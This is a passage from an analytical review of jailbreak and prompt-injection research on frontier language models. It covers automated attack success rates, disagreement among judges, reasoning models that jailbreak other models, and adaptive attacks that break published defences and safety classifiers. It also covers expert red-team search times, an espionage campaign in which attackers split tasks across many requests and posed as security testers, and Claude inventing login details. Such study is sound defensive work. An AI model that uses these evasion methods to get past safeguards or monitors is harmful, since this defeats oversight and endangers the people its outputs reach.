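Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, updated several of these methods for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through a standard API, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models without active refusal training, which Franco ran on local hardware so that their own refusals would not interfere with the test.

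Besides PAIR, TAP and one-shot persuasion, Franco tried six fixed templates on each request, including encodings and stock role play. During each attack, one model scored the replies to steer the attack. Five judge models from different companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) then assessed every apparent success. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

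| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Refinement loop (PAIR), on part of the requests | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The combined row is the fairest comparison because all three models faced both attacks on the same requests. The newest model did worst, and persuasion accounts for most of the difference. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewrite with no feedback worked almost as often as a full tree search. The fixed templates almost never worked, so testing Opus 4.8 with them alone would have given a success rate about 50 times lower than testing it with tree search.

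Most successes came within two steps. Under tree search, slightly more than half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. That search stopped after three steps, so its results don't show what a much longer search would find. However, PAIR ran for up to 12 rounds, and most of its successes against Opus 4.8 also came in the first two.

The models had different weak spots. Under tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models stayed at or near zero. Fable 5.1's rate on psychological manipulation was 45.6%, and Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1, the newest model (5.5%), than against Fable 5 (10.2%).

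Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies. It returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. For persuasion the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. That is fair for the replies that contain text, but the rates in the table better describe how often an attacker succeeds, because an empty reply stops an attack just as a refusal does.

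The biggest caveat is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and with a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness could come from a stronger attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise all the success rates by a similar factor, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and tree search less than twice as often. I find this only partly convincing, because better writing should help a one-shot rewrite most, while tree search gives a weaker writer several chances to recover. The fall in child-safety successes is better evidence that the model itself changed, since a stronger attacker should not make a target safer. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much of the difference comes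 from the attacker.

The PAIR results are also incomplete, covering 38 of 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. Franco dropped the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost. The judges saw only replies that the first scorer had flagged, so the study misses any harmful reply that the scorer overlooked. Nobody checked a large sample by hand. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a deployed model, which would lower the rates.

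### Why published success rates disagree

Franco's PAIR results show how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. The panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged against Opus 4.8. Since 333 were upheld, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 requests. With the scorer as the only judge, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%, three times the rate of about 16% for tree search on the same basis. One likely reason for so many false positives is that PAIR had up to 96 tries per request and stopped at the first flagged success. Each try could produce a false positive, which would end the search before it found a real success.

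Judges also disagree about the same text. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies as harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. If Franco had required all five votes, the combined rates would have been 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have had the highest rate, at 10.39% compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule.

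The judge's instructions also affect which answers it flags as harmful. Gautam and colleagues compared their three judges with human labels on 1,100 answers. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, people agreed that only 66.5% of the answers the judges flagged were harmful, because the judges also flagged answers that merely engaged with the topic. Instructions to judge whether the answer would help someone do harm raised this to 91.3%, but reduced the share of harmful answers that the judges caught from 90.6% to 86.0%.

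False alarms distort low rates most. In a test by Chao and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of harmless answers and missed 7% of harmful ones. If a target gives harmful answers 5% of the time, a judge with those error rates will report

0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 20%

At a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will be about 55%. Plain refusals are easier to recognise than many of the answers in that test, so the error in a real campaign may be smaller.

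Attack success rates also depend on which requests are tested. PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 on 48% of requests in Chao and colleagues' test and on 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' test, which used different requests and a different judge. Franco's results by subcategory show how much the mix of requests can change an average. Small request sets also make the measured rate noisier. With 100 requests and a true rate of 5%, a campaign will nearly always produce between 1 and 10 successes, which is too wide a range for ranking two models that both resist attacks well.

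The number of tries can matter more than the method. If each try has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 26% after ten tries and 95% after a hundred. Real tries are not independent, since some requests fail however they are worded, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without the number of tries.

Researchers also count successes differently. Franco's templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. Each request was attempted six times, so the templates broke at most 1.02% of requests. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Their agent starts with a library of 16 attack methods and, where those fail, writes new ones and tries again. This raised the success rate on AdvBench by 17.5 percentage points on average, and by 48.6 points against GPT-5.4. Extra attempts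 can't lower a rate counted this way, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better methods.

### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 97.14%, one of the highest published, using an even more generous way of counting. The study gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, and had each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. The attackers could plan in a chain of thought that the targets did not see. They typically opened with harmless remarks and escalated, and 85% of their messages used flattery or tried to build rapport.

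The researchers repeated this for 70 harmful requests, and 68 of them drew the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings. One such reply out of 360 was enough for a request to count as a success. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 12.9%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9%.

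Hagendorff and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes models better at breaking other models' safeguards, so progress in capability could erode safety. As evidence, they report that when DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, was the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies received the highest harm score. Reasoning evidently helps but is not enough. Qwen3 235B does reason, but it did badly because it often revealed its plan or lost track of its role as attacker. The attackers also needed detailed instructions, since simply telling them to jailbreak the target failed.

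The researchers also tried adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking, only 5 of 900 prompts then led to the highest harm score. They tested this on ten requests, and the attacker had no instructions for getting around the reminder.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Much of the research on defences relies on weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions examined 12 published defences. Most had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the original tests had mostly replayed old attacks or used weak automatic ones. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence and tuned it to that defence, drawing on gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in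 which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts, and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences rely on prompting. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after untrusted material. Standard prompt injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated circuit breakers, a defence that modifies a model's activations, on every HarmBench request.

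Separate filters did little better. Attacks got past three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as in the first run. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

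These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how much work it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and they gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. They still consider filters useful against casual attackers. On a selected subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

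### Training the defender against the attacker

Several of the failed defences trained models on fixed collections of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same approach failed for image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when training continually searched for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Casper and colleagues based their view that adversarial weakness is tractable on this kind of training, called robust optimisation. It raises the lowest reward that any wording of a request can produce, averaged over requests. Nobody can calculate that minimum for a language model, so a model trained to attack has to estimate it.

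In self-play, attacker and defender train together. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and usually for staying useful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares this with training a defender against an attacker that never changes. Self-play improved robustness by a further 17.33%, and the defender also did better on a test of general helpfulness. The method also made a version of Llama 3.1 8B without working refusals much safer, so it does not depend on earlier safety training.

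The attackers in that study stayed more varied than one that trained alone, which makes sense because a defender that learns to resist an attack removes the reward for repeating it. But this pressure is not always enough. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Microsoft researchers trained an attacker alone, first on single prompts and then on conversations, before alternating updates between attacker and defender. The defenders became competitively safe and kept their general usefulness, but the attacker's prompts grew more alike during training, much as they had for Perez and colleagues in 2022. This is a problem because a defender trained against a narrow attacker gets little practice against other kinds of attack.

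Training an attacker against several defenders at once may help. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that started as a model trained to help without refusing. Early experiments used only one defender, and moving to a larger, varied group made the attacks more diverse. The attacker could try out prompts on a defender before choosing one, and the defender then continued from that attack. The attacker kept improving during training, and the defenders became more robust to attacks they had not trained on.

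The Go experiments suggest some caution about such results, because training KataGo against a series of attackers did not reliably protect it from an attacker outside that series. Developers therefore need to test a self-trained defender against an attacker it did not train with, such as a coding agent that writes its own program.

Developers also need to repeat the tests, because a new version can lose resistance, as Fable 5.1 apparently did with persuasion. At the cost Gautam and colleagues report, a developer could afford to run a campaign before every release. Using the same attacker, requests and judges each time makes the versions comparable, which was the difficulty with Franco's second round. But a fixed attacker becomes a weaker test as attack methods improve, so developers should also test each new version against the strongest attacker available at the time.

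## Tests by human experts and government evaluators

An automated campaign measures how many harmful requests get through. Skilled human testers usually measure how many hours they need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. A model might resist 97% of an automated attacker's requests and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert can find in an afternoon.

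The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, runs such tests on systems from the leading AI companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) counts a search for a jailbreak as finished when one technique reliably draws out forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The accuracy requirement excludes jailbreaks that work only by confusing the model, which then gets the details wrong.

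An attack on a computer network takes a model many steps, in which it runs tools, reads the results and decides what to try next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the length of such an attack at dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because an attacker who needed a new one at every turn would do worse at the task and face exponentially rising costs.

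That argument depends on what happens after a block. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on 95% of turns. If one block ends the task, the attacker finishes a 50-turn task 8% of the time and a 100-turn task 0.6% of the time. If the attacker can rephrase and retry the blocked turn, 100 turns take about 105 attempts. The attacker's effort rises exponentially with task length only if a block does lasting damage, for instance by closing the account.

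### How long the search takes

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some took far longer to jailbreak than others. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

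Each figure comes from one search, so luck could play a large part. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, a search that ends after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the average search time. If two systems were equally hard to break, a gap this large in this direction would appear in only about one in 43 pairs of searches. A real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation, but the institute chose this pair as an example of progress, which weakens the inference.

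The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) gave search times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies had concentrated their defences on biology, where there are also fewer legitimate requests to avoid blocking. Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort rather than more intelligent models. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

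In 2026 the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The institute had needed seven hours for biology a year or so earlier, but the two searches covered different subjects, so the similar times don't show whether safeguards had stopped improving.

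### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested its next release, GPT-5.6, more than any earlier one. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used computing time equal to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. OpenAI judged each jailbreak by running the model on CyberGym, a test of reproducing real software vulnerabilities that takes up to hundreds of tool calls per task. With all blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best jailbreak, so the jailbreak reduced its ability by almost nothing. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

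Four private testing organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK institute tested in several rounds and reported its jailbreaks so that OpenAI could improve the safeguards between rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. Some kept working through long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to preserve the model's ability on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported by launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

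The zero on CyberGym therefore covers only one attack, as does KataGo's perfect record against the original ring attacker. The institute's results are better evidence about new attacks because its experts searched again after each repair.

They also had help that a criminal would lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces and immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had also supplied models with some guardrails removed and had switched off some of its enforcement. An outsider would have to guess at the policy and would risk losing accounts, so the institute's hours probably understate the time a lone outsider would need. But a criminal who finds a working technique can sell or post it, and others can then use it without having to find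 their own.

### Classifiers around the policy

Most of the improvement in search times came after developers added extra layers around the policy. The most important is the safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates many example requests and answers for each kind, and further steps translate them, reword them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier is trained on the requests and another on the answers. The second scores each reply as the policy writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

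This lets the developer add a new category of harm just by extending the list and generating more examples. But it also limits the classifier to recognizing disguises that resemble those in its training data, and attackers will look for others. Unlike the policy, a classifier does not have to follow instructions or be helpful, so it is less vulnerable to attacks that set a model's aims against one another.

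OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier detects whether a message concerns biology or hacking, then a slower reasoning model compares flagged material with a detailed policy and blocks anything that violates it. For its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. If the activations suggest harm, the system pauses the answer until a second check is complete.

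Filters that read the policy's activations may help with disguised requests. A filter that sees only the text has to decode a cipher itself, whereas the policy may already have decoded it, and its activations may show what the request means. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters assumes the filter works separately from the model, so it does not directly cover this design.

OpenAI measured how much its whole monitoring system catches, using a deliberately difficult set of examples.

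| Check | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If the two checks made independent mistakes, and the overall figure counts anything that either one catches, the overall detection rates would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for hacking, but the actual rate for hacking is barely higher than for the answer check alone. Conversations that get past one check tend to get past the other too, which is what an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak needs. The examples include borderline cases, so the system probably catches a larger share of blatant requests.

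A company with classifiers can also relax the policy a little. In tests without the classifiers, the GPT-5.6 Sol policy responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology requests, slightly below 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of scores the safety margin. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer than they are may therefore unblock only requests in this margin, not dangerous ones.

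Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do for legitimate reasons. They should allow ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and installing security updates. Low-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, fall in between. Anthropic is not very worried about these but still blocks a large fraction of them, and this group overlaps heavily with the safety margin.

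Because attackers are rare, most blocked users are innocent. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those while blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of blocks are mistakes. Halving the number of harmful requests it misses would stop two or three more per million. If that meant blocking 2% of harmless requests, the classifier would block about 10,000 more of them per million.

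Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a larger margin than any of the company's earlier models. When its classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days this happened to a journalist who asked what protein is, though the question soon got a normal answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries set off the safeguards.

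### Trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its classifiers in three trials by paying outsiders or challenging the public to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the latest.

| Trial | Estimated effort | Universal jailbreaks found | Effect on harmless requests |
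|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited attackers | More than 3,000 hours | None | Refused too many to be practical |
| Cheaper version, public challenge in February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One | Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Second generation, 2026 | About 1,700 hours | None | Refused 0.05% of real traffic |

In the first trial, 183 people tried to make a protected Claude model answer ten forbidden questions with one technique, and nobody got answers to all ten. A lighter version of the protection cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to the computing required. In the public challenge, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a technique that Anthropic judged universal. The second generation of the protection saves computing by running a small check on the model's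 activations and passing only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. Its testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

These results depend heavily on the refusal threshold. The prototype held up partly because it refused so many requests, too many for Anthropic to have sold it. The second generation's result is more impressive because it held up while refusing very little, though its testers spent about half as long on it.

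### The record of Fable 5

Anthropic says that thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it wrote on June 30, 2026, that nobody had yet discovered one. It also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

People had claimed smaller jailbreaks by then. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one shortly after launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. This finding led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude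 Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as minor. A new classifier now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming requests.

Whether a technique counts as a serious jailbreak depends on its capability gain, meaning how far it takes the attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 that adds up scores for capability gain, the range of tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A technique with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before the flaw was public, but would score 0 today.

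The scale is sensible, but a company that grades attacks on its own product has an interest in low scores. The draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise a score but never lower it. Someone still has to choose which other tools to compare the jailbreak with, and most of the disagreement over Fable 5 was about that choice.

Fable 5's record looks better than GPT-5.6's, but different people tested the two systems, with different access and rules. A fair comparison would give the same experts the same time and inside information on both.

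### What a failed search proves

Finding a jailbreak proves that the tested version of the system is vulnerable, while a failed search gives only a rough lower limit on the effort needed to find one. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about one in 1,000 per hour, so similar testers would need at least about 1,000 hours on average. That is half a year of full-time work for one person, but ten people could do it in under three weeks.

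Assuming a constant chance favors the defender. The 183 people in Anthropic's first trial averaged about 16 hours each, and many of them must have tried the same obvious ideas. A single team that spent 3,000 hours building on its own partial successes might get much further.

Better tools can also make the hours spent on earlier expert tests irrelevant. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attacker only needs to know whether the classifier flagged each attempt, which any user can usually tell. The search triggers many flags before it succeeds, so a company that looks for patterns across an account has a better chance of stopping it than one that judges each conversation separately. Expert tests that switch enforcement off don't measure this part of the defence.

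Many hours of testing also give little assurance about harms the testers did not look for. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes a case from 2025, when GPT-5 underwent about 5,000 hours of testing. Within a day of its release, at least three groups claimed to have broken it, and two of them had obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Those instructions are easy to find elsewhere, and the groups did not show that their methods worked on biological weapons, so GPT-5 may still have strong defences against the worst misuse.

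Testers have to start again after a repair, because the system they attacked has changed. The repair may remove a weakness or, as retraining KataGo did, leave others that a new attacker can find. The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 are a better guide to the effects of repairs than any single long search.

### Newer models

OpenAI put more work into the policy itself for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. These refusal rates come from a fixed set of tests, so they cannot be converted into hours of expert search. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which he considered a partial fix.

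A successful jailbreak now gives an attacker access to a more capable model. The UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a typical run cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The institute tested versions without the public guardrails, so the result shows what the safeguards have to hold back but doesn't measure how well they work. If an expert could still break the safeguards in six hours, they would gain far more capability than they did with GPT-5.5.

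Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 likewise does not cover its successor, Fable 5.2, which arrived in November with different weights to attack.

### Models anyone can download

None of these layers protects an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can switch the classifiers off. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. When FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, low-skilled attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time using a public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a public technique keeps working on them.

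Downloadable models limit what strong safeguards on closed models can achieve. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard that holds for a year on a closed model may therefore stop mattering after about six months, when attackers can download a model with similar skills. The institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can fix vulnerable systems before the capability spreads.

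### A public contest against agents

Agents that read web pages and email are exposed to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large public contest that the UK institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI to test this weakness. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic settings and tried to make them break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

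That is only about 3.3% of attempts, but it is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The researchers then ran the most effective attacks against 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks often transferred between models and between tasks, so an attacker could develop one on their own agent and use it on someone else's.

More capable models were not reliably safer. UK AISI found that a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to the contest's attacks. Later models resist known prompt injections much better. On OpenAI's tests of attacks hidden in search results and function outputs, the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 94.6%, which again suggests that resistance comes more from specific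 training than from general ability. Those tests use known attacks, whereas people in the contest could invent new ones when old ones failed.

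## Attacks on deployed systems and the risk in high-stakes use

Someone who attacks a deployed product faces live filters and may lose their account, but a successful attack affects real data and real people. Outsiders rarely see such attacks, so most public knowledge of them comes from companies that found misuse in their own logs and chose to publish it.

### A spying campaign run mostly by Claude

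Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic reported that the group breached a small number of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

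The attackers told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks so that Claude seldom saw their purpose. These tasks resemble the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues had described two years earlier. The attackers needed no cipher or computer-generated suffix. People stepped in only at a few points, such as to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it.

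Safety training can do little about an attacker who falsely claims to be a professional security tester. These testers attack their clients' networks with permission, and an honest one would type much the same words. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people who make this claim are telling the truth. A model that believes the claim will help the one liar, but refusing everyone who makes it would turn away 999 legitimate customers. The customer's account provides better evidence than the prompt, because the company can check who the customer is or notice that one customer is scanning 30 unrelated organisations.

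Anthropic has since moved in this direction with its stronger models. It intends the classifiers on Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development for everyone until it has better ways to limit this work to users it knows are legitimate.

The account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used. Nobody else can read its logs, and it has an interest in appearing vigilant. But it did report that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check Claude's work, so the 80% to 90% figure probably overstates how much they could leave to it.

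Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a malware research catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists it under 37 GTG labels, compared with one for the espionage report. The count reflects how many operations the company was tracking, but not how many involved a jailbreak or did any damage.

### The suspension of Fable 5

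In June 2026, a bypass with no known victims had much larger consequences. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that block dangerous requests. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to NDTV's *Cyber Leaders Urge Trump Administration To Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

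Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes their method, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave the model code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when asked to repair it. The model had to find the flaws to write the patches, so an attacker could use the same method to locate weaknesses. The researchers then manually turned the model's output into scripts that tested the patches.

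On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

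Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and two weeks of negotiation followed. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

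### How serious the bypass was

Fortune (2026) reported that officials argued the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, officials regarded Amazon's findings as proof of a national security problem. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said it had imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request. Sacks also said, according to Fortune (2026), that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return quickly.

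Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor, already known and simple enough for other public models to find without a bypass. Weaker models matched Fable's results in the company's later tests, which supported this.

These comparisons show that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new on the code Amazon chose, but the government could reasonably worry about other code. Known flaws are the ones existing tools are most likely to find, whereas Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A more informative test would have applied the bypass to flaws that weaker models miss, much as OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's hacking ability under a jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no abilities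 unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

The one exploit that Fable wrote in Amazon's tests also counts against the safeguards, because the classifiers let through a kind of request they were meant to stop. The harm was negligible if a much smaller model could write the same exploit.

Moussouris thought that any attempt to fix the weakness would only make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic's fix partly supports her view: its new classifier blocks the technique, but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign uses.

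The new block adds little protection against the attack Amazon demonstrated, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The block matters for harder flaws that Fable might find but Opus 4.8 would miss.

### The demand for unbreakable guardrails

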